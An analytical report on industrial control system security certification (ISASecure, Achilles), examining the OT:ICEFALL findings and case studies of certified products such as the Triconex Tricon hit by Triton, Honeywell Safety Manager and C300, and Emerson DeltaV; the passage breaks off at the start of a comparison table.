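The IEC standard does not prevent an assessor from running its own fuzz tests. CIP, an open-source project that maintains a software base for industrial equipment, reports that an assessor did this when evaluating its platform against part 4-2. The assessor ran a commercial fuzz-testing tool on four of the network protocols, and the platform passed. CIP's security working group says it has no experience with such tools to share with its users. An audit of a developer without that experience would find no robustness testing to review, so only an independent test would produce a result.

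Buyers could easily have missed the change. Ristaino announces the end of testing by certification bodies, but later slides in the same presentation still show a communication robustness test as part of the product evaluation and list it under CSA. On another slide, Ristaino promises products that are "Robust against network attacks and free from known security vulnerabilities". The scan supports the claim about known vulnerabilities, for those it can detect on the day it runs. After 2019, the claim about network attacks rests mainly on the manufacturer's own tests.

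### How certificates age

An ISASecure certificate applies to a particular version of a product. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Component Security Assurance* (2019) gives the example of "component model 234, version 1.9", certified at level 2 to CSA 1.0.0, the edition of the rules that the laboratory applied. Ristaino adds that the certificate covers the configuration that the manufacturer declared. If the manufacturer declared that the web server was off, a plant that turns it on is using a configuration that the laboratory did not assess.

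If every new release needed a new certificate, a manufacturer might delay a security fix, or a plant might refuse to install it, to keep a certified version. To avoid this, the institute distinguishes between updates and upgrades.

An update is an incremental change that deals with a vulnerability, a bug, or a problem with reliability or operation. Updates remain certified automatically as long as the manufacturer's development process keeps its SDLA certificate, which requires an audit every three years. An upgrade adds a feature and needs a new assessment and a new certificate. For example, if version 1.9.1 of a controller fixes a crash caused by a certain packet, the certificate for version 1.9 carries over, but if version 2.0 adds remote access from a phone, the manufacturer has to go back to the laboratory.

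This removes a bad incentive, and for most small fixes it is probably the right trade-off. The drawback is that even a large change counts as an update if it adds no features. A manufacturer might rewrite much of the protocol stack to fix one bug. The new code could contain new faults, and no laboratory would examine it before it reached the plant. After many such updates, a product's software can be quite different from what the laboratory assessed.

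When a modified product does need another assessment, laboratories can reuse earlier results after working out which ones the modification has affected. Until 2015 the institute's rules framed this decision in terms of cost-effectiveness. That year the institute replaced cost-effectiveness with confidence in the evidence, which is a better guide to whether an old result still applies.

### The move from EDSA to CSA

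The institute gave manufacturers several years to switch, because industrial products take a long time to develop. The rules depended on when work on a release began:

- If secure development of the release started after 31 March 2020, the laboratory had to use CSA.
- If it started before that date, and the manufacturer submitted the product before 31 March 2023, the manufacturer could choose between CSA and EDSA.

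Existing EDSA certificates did not expire on either date. Devices certified under EDSA 2.1.0 or 3.0.0 can keep their certificates through any number of updates, and the policy sets no final date for doing so. A manufacturer can also convert an EDSA certificate to CSA by having a laboratory evaluate the device against the new or different requirements.

Controllers stay in service so long that plants will have devices with both EDSA and CSA certificates for years. The newer CSA certificate is not stronger in every respect, because a controller with an EDSA 3.0.0 certificate met the same component standard and an outside laboratory also tested how it handled malformed and heavy traffic. However, the controller may have been updated several times since that test, while a recent CSA certificate reflects a newer review of the product and a closer audit of its maker's testing.

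### The programme in 2026

ISASecure still operates under its 2019 rules. It lists CSA 1.0.0 as the latest version of its component certificate, so the robustness test has not returned as a task for the certification body. ISASecure has also added a component certificate, ICSA, for devices in the industrial internet of things, and *ICSA-200* (2022) sets out how laboratories qualify to issue it. ISASecure now advertises a programme for assessing the security of whole industrial sites as well.

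The general description of CSA is free, but ISASecure charges non-members for the detailed requirements of the functional assessment, the vulnerability scan and the development audit. Some of the old EDSA protocol test specifications are still free to download, so a plant owner can look up how a laboratory tested a controller's handling of TCP in 2018. The owner has to pay to see what an auditor must now ask about the manufacturer's own tests.

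## How often do researchers find basic flaws in certified industrial products?

OT:ICEFALL, a study by the security company Forescout, examined 45 families of industrial products and reported at least one basic flaw in every one, although about three-quarters of the products had a security certificate. The study is the main evidence on this question, and it gives buyers good reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a product is secure. It is weaker evidence that evaluators did their work badly, because most of the certified products had an Achilles certificate, and Achilles did not test authentication or the other functions in which Forescout found most of the flaws.

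### How the researchers examined the products

Operational technology (OT) is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The name Icefall, after the stop that follows Base Camp on the route up Everest, refers to Project Basecamp, which studied five PLC models about ten years earlier and introduced the phrase "insecure by design". Wetzels and colleagues wanted to know whether a decade of standards and certificates had improved the equipment that plants use.

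The researchers chose products common on the networks of Forescout's customers, which include large corporations and public infrastructure operators. The products came from ten manufacturers, including Siemens, Honeywell, Emerson and Schneider Electric.

For each product, the researchers read the manuals and listed the security features, including some that a manufacturer might not advertise as security features, such as a physical key switch. They then operated the device and recorded its network traffic. A recording contains only the commands sent while it was made, so they also reverse-engineered the software that builds and reads the messages. Once they understood a protocol, they checked whether it restricted who could send commands, kept passwords secret, protected messages from tampering and prevented a sender from taking the device offline. A second researcher reviewed every finding,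 and the team checked its conclusions through experiments and with the manufacturers.

A black-box test like Achilles required none of this knowledge. OT:ICEFALL was closer to what a patient attacker would do.

### What they found

Wetzels and colleagues reported 53 CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Of these, 21 could give an attacker passwords or other credentials, often because the product sent them unencrypted over the network or had a fixed password built in. Another 18 let an attacker alter firmware, files or settings, and 10 let an attacker run code on the device.

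The researchers found that 78 percent of the products could not verify that firmware was genuine, because they did not check for a cryptographic signature from the manufacturer. Such a signature lets a device confirm who produced an update and whether anyone has changed it. Some products relied on a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of the file. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can usually calculate a new one.

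None of the products checked a signature on control logic, the program that the plant's engineers write. If the controller on the heated tank were one of these products, it could not distinguish the engineers' program from an attacker's version that holds the steam valve open. Most of the products also translated control logic into machine code that runs directly on the processor, so an attacker who could load a program could often take over the whole controller. The exact share of products that translated it this way is unclear, because *An Innovative, Automated Approach to Leveraging Threat Intel for Modern Threat Detection* (Chen, 2023) gives both 52 and 73 percent on the same slide.

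A key switch can block unauthorised programs, but only if it has separate positions for running and programming. Just 17 percent of the products had such a switch, although most of the safety controllers did, according to Forescout's June 2022 technical report *OT ICEFALL*.

An attacker has to reach a device before using any of these flaws, and manufacturers often advise plants to protect the surrounding network. Plants don't always manage this, and Forescout found more than 5,000 of the affected devices on the public internet.

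### Why the totals differ

Forescout has published several totals for the same project, and Wetzels and Hassanien (2023) explain most of the differences in *Concluding OT:ICEFALL*. Forescout announced 56 vulnerabilities in June 2022, though it withheld details of some at Schneider Electric's request. It added three in Festo and CODESYS products in November 2022 and two in WAGO controllers in June 2023. The project's current web page, Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL*, gives the resulting total of 61 vulnerabilities, across 13 manufacturers. Wetzels and colleagues do not explain why their March 2023 paper has 53.

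The number of products is a more serious problem. The paper describes 45 product families that the team inspected, but its list has only 23 entries, some of which combine several products. The control logic sample in the 2022 report also has 45 families, 36 from Forescout's own research and nine from earlier published work. If these are the same 45, nine may have been included because somebody had already found flaws in them. That would make the finding that every product had a flaw less surprising.

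### Which certificates the products had

Wetzels and colleagues give the certified share as 74 percent. Forescout's chart divides this by scheme, and DuoCircle's *A Summary of Forescout's OT:ICEFALL Outlining 56 Vulnerabilities in Vendors Worldwide* repeats the figures:

| Certificate | Share of product families | What the scheme examined |
|---|---|---|
| Achilles Level 1 | 26% | Robustness against malformed and heavy traffic |
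| Achilles Level 2 | 18% | The same, with more tests and higher traffic rates |
| ISASecure CSA, including the older EDSA | 12% | Security functions and development process of a component |
| ISASecure SSA | 6% | Security of a whole control system |
| CSPN, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI | 3% | IT security, with a method based on the international Common Criteria standard |
| None | 26% | |

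The certified rows add up to 65 percent, nine points short of 74 percent. The other nine points may be products with more than one certificate, if Forescout counted them separately.

The percentages also cannot be shares of 45 products, because 33 out of 45 is 73 percent and 34 out of 45 is 76 percent. They all fit a total of 34, which would mean that 25 product families had a certificate. Fifteen of those had only an Achilles certificate, seven had one from ISASecure or ANSSI, and three are unaccounted for.

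Achilles overlaps very little with IEC 62443-4-2, the standard for the security functions of components, although Forescout describes the two as similar. A controller with no authentication could pass Achilles. So when the headline figure includes an Achilles-certified product that accepts commands from anyone, the evaluator has not necessarily missed anything. The buyer may have misunderstood what the certificate covers, perhaps with the manufacturer's encouragement.

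Wetzels and colleagues make the stronger claim that the products certified to IEC 62443 had flaws that evaluation against the standard should have caught. This is a real criticism of the evaluations, but it seems to rest on only six to nine product families.

Even for those, it is unclear what the evaluators had examined. Forescout took each product's certification status from documentation, datasheets and marketing material. Neither the report nor the paper shows whether the flaws were in the firmware version, interfaces and settings that the certificate covered. Some may have been in parts of the product that the certificate excluded. Such an exclusion does not protect buyers who are unaware of it, but the remedy would then be a wider certification scope rather than more careful testing.

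### Why an evaluator could miss such flaws

Forescout's main explanation is that evaluators often check only that a security function is present. OT:ICEFALL included twelve products with flawed authentication, such as sending the password unencrypted or using the same key in every device. Forescout lists 14 similar cases from earlier research. All of these products had authentication, so a check for its presence would have passed them.

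Part of the problem is that assessors have little time. According to Forescout, they typically spend between a few days and two weeks on the functional assessment of all of a product's relevant interfaces. Forescout's researchers recorded how long they took to understand the proprietary protocols of 17 product families. A single simple protocol took between one day and two weeks of one person's work, and a complex control system with several protocols took five to six months. An assessor who has to start from recorded traffic could spend the whole assessment on one engineering protocol.

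Manufacturers could save the assessor most of this work by providing a specification of the protocol. Forescout notes that assessors sometimes get the source code without a specification. It is then easiest to leave the protocol out of the scope.

Some robustness tests work on proprietary protocols. Forescout also argues that such tests can cover only open protocols, because the tester has to know the rules to break them, but this applies only to tests built from a grammar. Wetzels and colleagues cite PropFuzz, a tool that Niedermaier and colleagues built in 2017 to fuzz proprietary industrial protocols while monitoring the controller's outputs. Niedermaier's team tried it on two PLCs and found three critical vulnerabilities. A certification body could therefore have tested engineering protocols, at least in part.

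The vague security levels in IEC 62443, another of Forescout's explanations, probably matter less here. Even a weak attacker who can listen to the traffic can read an unencrypted password, so defining the attacker more precisely would not have changed the result.

Forescout recommends that certification bodies refuse any product with an insecure feature that defeats a security function within the scope of the certification. If an evaluator has only confirmed that a function exists, the security level on the certificate should reflect that. This second change would cost little and give buyers a more accurate idea of what they are getting.

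### A password check in the wrong place

Forescout's clearest example of a function that is present but useless is authentication that happens only in the client, the program on the user's computer. Siemens' WinCC OA, software for supervising a plant from a central screen, had this fault. Its client and server exchange messages in an older proprietary protocol that has no authentication of its own, inside an encrypted connection. Wetzels and Hassanien explain how the default login worked before version 3.17. In outline:

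1. The operator types a name and password into the client.
2. The client fetches the stored credentials from the system's database.
3. The client compares the two. If they match, it opens the control screens.
4. The operator gives a command, the client sends it, and the server carries it out.

The server takes no part in step 3 and accepts the command in step 4 without any proof that the login succeeded. An attacker who can reach the server can therefore send commands from a different program that never asks for a password. The encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the messages, but it does not prove that the sender has logged in.

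An assessor who only tried right and wrong passwords in the client would record that authentication is present. To find the fault, she would have to send the server a command from another program without logging in. This test is short unless she has to work out the protocol first.

WinCC OA can fix this flaw by having the server check the password, and client-side checking has not been the default since version 3.17. Some plants still use the old method because it fits better with single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many programs. Their operators would learn little about their own settings from even a thorough evaluation of the newer defaults. Forescout does not say whether WinCC OA was among the certified products, so the example explains how an evaluator could miss such a flaw but does not prove that one did.

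Authentication can be inadequate even when the check is not left to the client. The engineering protocol for Schneider Electric's Modicon controllers originally had no authentication, and the company then added a check in the client. In a later version, the controller took part in the login but did not use a secret to tie later commands to it, so someone who had listened to the traffic could still forge commands. Both revisions had a working password prompt, so both would probably have passed a test for the presence of authentication.

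### Certified processes and certified robustness

Wetzels and Hassanien classify the Modicon change as an incomplete patch, one that fixes a reported problem without removing its cause. IEC 62443-4-1, the standard for development processes, requires manufacturers to look for the root cause of a vulnerability and for related problems in their other products. Wetzels and Hassanien report that organisations certified to this standard still release incomplete patches and build other companies' incomplete patches into their products.

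ISASecure lets products keep their certificates through updates because it relies on the manufacturers' certified processes. If certified manufacturers often release incomplete patches, this rule is too generous. Wetzels and Hassanien don't know how often this happens, and they call for a quantitative study to find out whether the cases are isolated.

Wetzels and Hassanien also offer some evidence about the one thing Achilles did test, the software that handles basic network traffic. In earlier projects, Forescout and other researchers had found many flaws in this kind of software, and six of the affected products had Achilles Level 2 certificates. Two were operating systems for embedded devices, and the others were a Siemens power meter, a Schneider Electric motor drive, an ABB controller and a Rockwell communications module. Wetzels and Hassanien consider the flaws shallow and say that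 these flaws cast "serious doubt" on the quality of the fuzz testing.

These flaws are a fairer test of Achilles than the missing authentication, because a fuzz test should find shallow flaws in how a device handles malformed packets. But six examples do not give a failure rate, since Wetzels and Hassanien do not report how many certified products were free of these flaws. They also do not check whether the certification testing covered the protocol and firmware version in which each flaw was found.

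At least two of the manufacturers also had a certified development process. The affected products predated those certificates, and Wetzels and Hassanien suspect that the manufacturers applied the certified practices only to new products. Because plants rarely replace controllers, it could take a long time for them to benefit from those practices.

### A shared component with flaws listed under one name

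Evaluators can also miss a flaw that has already been published. ProConOS is a runtime, the software inside a PLC that repeatedly reads the inputs, runs the control program and sets the outputs. Phoenix Contact sells it to other manufacturers, who build it into their own controllers and sometimes rename it. Forescout found that products from 13 manufacturers, including ABB, KUKA and Yokogawa, use the runtime or its protocols.

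Researchers had reported two vulnerabilities in the ProConOS protocols, and the catalogue listed them in 2014 and 2019. Both entries named only Phoenix Contact and its own PLCs. A separate entry for a Yokogawa controller was added in 2016. According to Forescout, this entry describes the same problem as the 2014 one, but the entry doesn't mention the connection. A plant with another manufacturer's ProConOS controller could have searched the catalogue for its product and found nothing.

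Forescout also confirmed that the runtime on many devices accepted control logic without authenticating it. The company asked for a new entry to cover all the affected manufacturers, and worked with Phoenix Contact, the German response team CERT@VDE and the US cybersecurity agency CISA to contact them. Each manufacturer still has to work out which flaws apply to its products. Some, for instance, use the runtime with their own protocols and so avoid the two older vulnerabilities.

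The same thing can happen with other shared software. CODESYS, a competing runtime, is in about 1,000 device models from more than 500 manufacturers. Festo shipped controllers with an unsafe CODESYS configuration that the catalogue already covered, but the entries didn't indicate that Festo's products were affected.

ISASecure's scan for known vulnerabilities depends on how complete and well labelled the vulnerability records are. If a scanner looks up flaws by manufacturer and model, it will miss any that the catalogue lists under another company's name, as well as any with no entry. Forescout reports that until a few years before 2022, insecure designs often got no entry because everyone in the field supposedly knew about them. An unauthenticated engineering protocol could therefore pass the scan just because nobody had recorded it.

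### Are certified products any better than uncertified ones?

OT:ICEFALL does not show whether certified products had fewer or less serious flaws than uncertified ones. About a quarter of the product families had no certificate, but neither Forescout nor Wetzels and colleagues compare them with the rest. Every product had at least one flaw, so the share of products with a flaw is the same in both groups.

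The 74 percent figure does not show whether certification affects flaws either. Forescout picked widely used products, and large manufacturers were early to seek certificates. In Industrial Cyber's *OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities raise few eyebrows, though OT cybersecurity defenses must be bolstered*, industrial security specialist Marco Ayala names Siemens, Emerson, Yokogawa, Honeywell and Schneider Electric as early adopters, and all five are in Forescout's sample. Most of the products would probably have been certified even if certificates had no effect on flaws.

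In a proper comparison, the same researchers would spend the same number of days testing certified controllers as uncertified ones of similar age and purpose, without knowing which were certified. They would count the flaws and grade their severity. Examining one model before and after its first certification would also help, because manufacturers that seek certificates may be more careful to begin with.

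Forescout also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software that monitors industrial networks and recommends network monitoring as a response to the flaws. This gives it a reason to stress how little buyers can trust devices and certificates. That is a good reason to be careful with Forescout's interpretation, but not to dismiss the flaws. CISA (2022) published advisories for the reported vulnerabilities, and most of the manufacturers eventually did the same for their own products.

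Manufacturers disputed some of the findings. Wetzels and colleagues accepted the manufacturer's view in fewer than five cases. They could not reach agreement on 11 to 14 issues, most of which involved two manufacturers, but published them. Without the disputed issues, around 40 of the 53 would remain.

Some of these disputes were about what counts as a vulnerability, not how the product behaves. Some manufacturers do not count an insecure option as a vulnerability if they keep it for compatibility with old equipment. Yokogawa, for example, refused a catalogue entry for unsigned firmware in one of its controllers. For a plant owner, the label matters less than whether the controller will accept altered firmware.

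Daniel dos Santos, who co-wrote the paper, told SecurityWeek that the push for certification could lead to a false sense of security. That is plausible, especially if a plant relaxes its other protections because a controller is certified, but OT:ICEFALL did not study how buyers behave.

The practitioners Industrial Cyber interviewed were less critical of certificates, though none of them worked for a certification body. Richard Robinson, who runs a monitoring company, said certification had always been a low bar. Yair Attar of the security company OTORIO wanted it to cover how a plant installs a device as well as the device itself. Ayala objected to the phrase "insecure by design" and preferred "slow to adapt", since engineers had built these systems to run reliably long before anyone expected attacks.

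Ayala also said that certification tests had revealed problems in many manufacturers' hardware and code that the manufacturers then had to fix. Forescout's method could not detect this benefit. If a manufacturer fixes a crash to pass Achilles, the flaw is gone before the product reaches a plant, and researchers who examine the product years later can count only the flaws that remain. Wurldtech reported failures only to the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot easily find out how many such fixes there were.

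## Which certified devices were later attacked or shown to be breakable?

In 2017 attackers took control of a Tricon safety controller at a plant in the Middle East. The Tricon was among the first products to pass Achilles Level 1, although it is unclear whether this controller ran the version Wurldtech had tested. Researchers later reported flaws in three other certified products, two from Honeywell and one from Emerson. At least some of those flaws were in the versions named on the certificates.

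A flaw counts against a certificate only if the certified version had it and the evaluators were supposed to examine the part of the product that contained it. The certificates and the advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA often show whether the certified version had the flaw. It is harder to tell whether the evaluators were supposed to examine the affected part, because a certificate is usually a page or two long and refers to a separate report for the details.

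### Triton and the Tricon safety controller

Wurldtech tested the Tricon in March 2007 at the manufacturer's headquarters in Irvine, California. That May, Triconex (2007), then part of Invensys, announced that Tricon version 10.3 had passed Achilles Level 1. The test traffic went through the communication module that connects the controller to the plant's network, while the controller ran an application program. According to Triconex, the tests never affected the controller's performance.

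Safety controllers were moving from proprietary connections to ordinary networks at the time, and Triconex wrote that it was increasingly important for them to be "fully protected from external hostile intrusions". Level 1 covered only a small part of this protection. Engineers program a Tricon with software called TriStation, which has its own protocol. TriStation messages travel inside UDP packets, and Level 1 tested how the controller handled the packets but not the commands inside them. CISA's analysis of the malware, *HatMan* (2019), reports that the protocol requires no authentication or encryption, although a plant can configure access control lists on the controller.

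The malware has three names: Triton, TRISIS and HatMan. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* attributes the attack to Russian hackers with ties to an institute called TsNIIKhM. They moved through the company's networks with valid logins and took advantage of poorly configured firewalls, according to MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks. In outline, the rest of the attack went like this:

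1. The attackers took over a computer on the network that served the safety controllers.
2. From that computer, the malware used the engineering protocol to load a new program into a controller, as an engineer would.
3. The program exploited a flaw in the controller's firmware to gain full privileges, then added a hidden function to the copy of the firmware running in memory.
4. The attackers could now use that function to read and change the controller's memory or run their own code on it.

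Step 2 required the controller's key switch to be in program mode, as ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) confirms. Dragos, the security company that found the malware that November, reports in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the plant had left the switch in that mode during normal operation. In the run position, the switch would have blocked the new program. After step 3, turning it back would not have stopped the attackers, because the altered firmware accepted their commands in any switch position.

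The plant discovered the attack because a fault in the malware tripped a controller into its safe state, and the plant shut down automatically. MITRE reports that operations stopped for more than a week. According to MITRE's separate entry on the malware, *Triton* (2019), the malware could reprogram the safety controller to let unsafe conditions persist. Dragos adds that an attacker would have needed detailed knowledge of the plant to cause physical damage this way, and that other safeguards might still have prevented an accident.

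The Tricon has three processor modules that run the same program and vote on the result. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. This safety feature was designed for random faults, such as a flipped bit in one module's memory, and works well against them. It offers little protection against someone who replaces the program, because all three modules then run the attacker's version.

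#### Did the attacked controller run the certified version?

CISA found that the malware worked on one model of processor module with firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4, which include the certified version, 10.3. In CISA's tests, it did not work on earlier or later versions. The controller at the plant therefore presumably ran a version in that range, but it is unclear which one. Dragos describes it only as an older controller.

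Even if the attacked Tricon did run version 10.3, the attack would be little evidence of how well Wurldtech tested it. The attackers relied on a protocol without authentication and on flaws in how the firmware handled system calls, which are requests a program makes to the firmware. The Level 1 tests covered neither, so a Tricon could pass them all and still have both weaknesses.

The certified firmware did contain the flaws, though. Version 10.3, which Wurldtech tested in 2007, was already in the vulnerable range, and the flaws became public only after the attack. Dragos, among the first to investigate, concluded in December 2017 that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the product. A month later Schneider Electric, which by then owned the Triconex brand, announced that it had used one, as CyberScoop's *Schneider Electric* reported. ICS-CERT's advisory lists two flaws, which government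 and company investigators found while studying the malware.

Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities* (2020) discloses several other flaws that are closer to what Achilles measured. They are in the communication modules of Tricon systems from version 10.0 to 10.5.3, a range that again includes 10.3. Wurldtech's traffic had passed through a module of this kind. Invensys's engineers had found and repaired the flaws before Schneider Electric bought the company, so customers who relied on this bulletin learned of them years later.

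#### What changed after the attack

According to the FBI, Schneider Electric addressed the firmware vulnerability with version 11.3, released in June 2018. Newer Tricons also add the missing authentication by requiring the controller and the workstation to prove their identities to each other. The company urged customers to move to the newer Tricon CX and described version 11.4 as compliant with IEC 62443.

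That version also had vulnerabilities. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009/3009X MP, 4351B/4352B/4355X TCM, and 4610X UCM* (2021) describes flaws in Tricon and Tricon CX versions 11.3 to 11.7 that could let an attacker reset a module. They are less serious than the flaws Triton exploited, because a reset does not give the attacker control, but robustness testing was originally meant to ensure that a device keeps running under hostile traffic.

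Triconex also earned ISASecure's SSA certificate at Level 1 in 2023. TÜV Rheinland's *Revision List* lists Tricon CX 11.9.1 or later and the TriStation engineering software as mandatory components. This certificate is broader than the 2007 test of the controller's network port because it covers a system that includes the software used to program the controller.

Triton is the only field attack covered here that hit a product line with a known certificate. The December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites is not evidence for or against certification, because it is unclear whether any of the equipment hit was certified.

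### Honeywell Safety Manager

Researchers, not attackers, exposed the flaws in the Honeywell and Emerson products. CISA's advisories for the next three products report no known public exploits that specifically target the flaws.

Honeywell's Safety Manager does the same job as the Tricon. The certification company exida certified Safety Manager to Achilles Level 1 in February 2010. In its announcement, exida (2010) quoted Honeywell engineer Kevin Staggs as saying that Honeywell had "gone to great lengths" to make its critical products secure by design.

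In June 2011 the Safety Manager became the first platform with an ISASecure certificate, according to exida (2011). The certificate (exida, 2011) is at Level 1 and applies only to firmware R145.1 on named hardware. It requires the plant to operate the device in an environment that meets the assumptions in the certification report. A later Level 1 certificate covers version R162.1 (exida, 2019).

Forescout's researchers reported four flaws in the product in 2022. CISA's *Honeywell Safety Manager* states which versions each one affects, so it is possible to compare them with the two certified versions:

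| Flaw | Versions affected | In R145.1 (certified 2011)? | In R162.1 (certificate dated 2019)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineering protocol has no authentication | All | Yes | Yes |
| The controller does not check that control logic is genuine | All | Yes | Yes |
| The firmware has no cryptographic signature | All | Yes | Yes |
| A password built into the firmware protects the start-up settings | Before R160.1 | Yes | No |

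This is a much firmer match than the Tricon's. The first certified version had all four flaws, and the later one still had three.

It is less certain that the evaluators made a mistake. Neither Achilles Level 1 nor ISASecure's robustness test covered any of these weaknesses. But ISASecure also assessed the product's security functions, and it seems that this assessment should have found the missing authentication. The most likely defence of the certificate is the controller's key switch. Honeywell told CISA that nobody can load control logic while the switch is locked, and that plants should limit which computers can send engineering commands to the controller. If the certification report assumed both precautions, the evaluators may have known about the unauthenticated protocol and accepted it.

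That would be a defensible decision for a Level 1 product, but a buyer could reasonably take the certificate to mean that the safety controller checks who is programming it. In fact, the plant's staff have to keep the switch locked. The Tricon had a similar switch, and the plant left it in the wrong position. Wetzels and colleagues point out that even a plant with strict rules has to unlock the switch for maintenance, and an attacker already on the network can wait for that moment.

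The built-in password is harder to defend. Eric Byres, writing for Tofino Security about Honeywell's early certificates, gave password management as an example of what ISASecure checked and Achilles did not. But the firmware that earned the first certificate contained a password that the device's owners could not manage. The evaluators may have considered it out of scope because an attacker needed access to the device's serial port to use it. That usually means being in the plant or controlling a computer connected to the port. Honeywell fixed the problem in October 2014, almost eight years before the advisory.

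Byres argued that an ISASecure certificate could be the difference between a product "riddled with vulnerabilities" and one designed to be secure. Dale Peterson, a consultant who had promoted Achilles, was more sceptical about Level 1, and Byres agreed with him that Level 1 was a positive trait but not a guarantee. The case of the Safety Manager supports Peterson's caution.

Two other certified Honeywell products also had reported vulnerabilities, but the affected versions are harder to match to the certified ones, so neither case proves that the certified release was vulnerable. The ControlEdge PLC was the first PLC to earn ISASecure's Level 2 certificate. CISA's *Honeywell ControlEdge* describes a missing authentication check, reported as part of OT:ICEFALL, that could give an attacker full control of the device. The Safety Manager SC received a Level 2 certificate from ISASecure (2018),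 and CISA's *Honeywell Experion PKS, Experion LX, PlantCruise by Experion, Safety Manager* (2024) lists it as affected.

### Honeywell Experion C300

The C300, the controller in Honeywell's Experion control system, runs industrial processes such as mixing a batch of chemicals. Other devices, like the Safety Manager, handle emergency shutdown. Wurldtech's *Honeywell's Experion PKS C300 Process Controller Achieves Achilles Level 1 Cyber-Security Certification* reports that the controller passed Achilles Level 1. The C300 gained its first ISASecure certificate in 2012, as announced in *cybersecurity assured* (2012).

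Honeywell then renewed the certification as it released new versions. Certificates from exida (2015) and exida (2018) cover releases R410 and R500 at Level 1 under the EDSA rules. In June 2022, exida (2022) certified release R520 at Level 2 under CSA, the scheme that replaced EDSA. This seems like the record a buyer would want, because Honeywell kept renewing the certification and moved up a level.

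About a year later, in July 2023, CISA published nine flaws that researchers at the security company Armis had found in Experion systems. CISA's *Honeywell Experion PKS, LX and PlantCruise* attributes five of them to the C300:

- Three could crash the controller when it handled certain messages badly.
- One could make it leak configuration data in response to a specially crafted message.
- One could let an attacker load malicious firmware.

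The other four were in the servers and operator stations. According to Industrial Cyber's *Armis researchers find nine vulnerabilities in Honeywell Experion platforms*, an attacker could use the flaws to change what a controller does while hiding the changes from the engineers' workstation.

CISA lists every version before R520.2 as affected, which includes R410 and R500. The 2022 certificate lists the version only as "R520", so it is unclear whether exida assessed R520.1 or R520.2. For at least one of the C300 flaws, the vulnerability record published by CIRCL, a computer security response centre in Luxembourg, lists builds of both releases as affected, including R520.2 builds that would seem safe from CISA's summary. The release that exida certified therefore almost certainly had that flaw, and if it was R520.1, it had all five.

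Fuzz testing is supposed to find faults like the three crashes. Armis found them in Honeywell's proprietary protocol between Experion servers and C300 controllers, but the laboratory's robustness test under EDSA covered only the six basic network protocols. The tests behind the R410 and R500 certificates would therefore have missed these faults, no matter how well the laboratory did its work.

The R520 certificate is a harder case for ISASecure. Under CSA, the laboratory had to audit Honeywell's robustness testing, and Honeywell had the specification and source code for its protocol. Thorough fuzzing by Honeywell's engineers would have had a good chance of finding at least one of the crashes, and the auditor should have asked why if they had not done it.

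The audit was not necessarily poor. The scope may have excluded the protocol, or Honeywell's tests may have been reasonable and still missed these particular messages, since no amount of fuzzing finds everything. One product also cannot show that audits work worse than laboratory tests. But of the cases here, this one comes closest to a failure within what the evaluators were supposed to examine.

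The malicious firmware problem belongs to a different part of the evaluation. Checking that new firmware is genuine is a security function, so the functional assessment should have looked at it.

The wording of the certificates also changed. The R410 and R500 certificates apply only to the specified version. The R520 certificate remains valid as long as Honeywell keeps its secure development certificate and maintains the release under the certified security practices. The stated conditions do not mention flaws that outsiders find, so buyers also have to check the advisories for those.

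### Emerson DeltaV

Emerson's DeltaV controller passed Achilles Level 1 in 2007 alongside the Tricon. In 2019 the whole DeltaV control system received the first ISASecure SSA certificate, at Level 1. Emerson (2019) said the certificate showed that its control and safety systems were "robust against network and system attacks".

Emerson's DeltaV certificate does not cover every version or component. *ISASecure SSA Certification for DeltaV and DeltaV SIS* (2020), Emerson's guide for customers, explains that the certificate starts with version 14.3 Feature Pack 1 and is based on a reference architecture, a typical arrangement of controllers, workstations, switches and firewalls that the evaluators examined together. The guide lists a dozen kinds of component that the architecture leaves out, including wireless gateways, remote input and output units, and any part that Emerson has retired.

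To match the certified system, a plant that installs the certified software also has to add protections, including antivirus software, a list of programs allowed to run, and a firewall at the system's upper boundary. Version 14.3 Feature Pack 1 needs another firewall in front of the controllers to block SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network equipment. Emerson later disabled the old version of SNMP in the devices themselves, and the next certified version no longer needs that firewall.

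In June 2022 Forescout's researchers reported six flaws in DeltaV. CISA's *Emerson DeltaV Distributed Control System* lists all versions of the main controllers as affected, but its section on repairs gives a more complicated picture:

- Several protocols had no authentication, including those for upgrading firmware and for communication between safety devices. The advisory describes no specific fix.
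- Three services had built-in passwords, although two of the services were off by default. Emerson had mitigated this in all supported versions.
- The maintenance interface used a weak login method. Emerson had corrected it in all supported versions.
- The firmware had no cryptographic signature. Emerson had corrected this in version 14.3.

The certified version therefore probably had the missing-authentication flaw but not the firmware flaw. The advisory does not give dates for the password and login fixes, so the device may also have had those flaws when exida assessed it.

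The firmware repair is some evidence in favour of certification. Emerson made it in version 14.3, and the first certificate came later, with that version's Feature Pack 1. Preparing for the evaluation may have prompted the change, though Emerson could have planned it anyway. Either way, customers who moved to the certified version got firmware checks that older versions lacked.

A certificate for a whole system can legitimately rely on firewalls to compensate for the missing authentication, because the evaluators assessed the firewalls too. An attacker outside the certified DeltaV system would have to get past them before sending a command to a controller. Consistent with this, CISA rates the missing authentication as exploitable only from an adjacent network and with high attack complexity. But the firewalls do much less against an attacker who has already taken over a workstation inside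 the system, as happened in the Triton attack.

Old code may also explain why such flaws remained. According to Emerson's guide, the certification process applied the new secure development practices to new code in the certified release. Protocols from earlier versions could have stayed in use without going through the same process. Wetzels and Hassanien suspected something similar at other certified manufacturers.

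Emerson's guide ends by disclaiming any warranty that the product protects a DeltaV system from cyberattacks. Such disclaimers are common, but this one describes what the certificate established more accurately than the announcement does.

### Comparing the cases

All four products had at least one serious weakness involving a proprietary protocol that the standard robustness tests did not cover. These are all cases where something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often certified devices fail. In the table, "tests" includes audits of the manufacturer's work.

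| Product and certificate | What the certificate covered | What failed | Did the certified version have the weakness? | Was it inside what the tests covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Field attack** | | | | |
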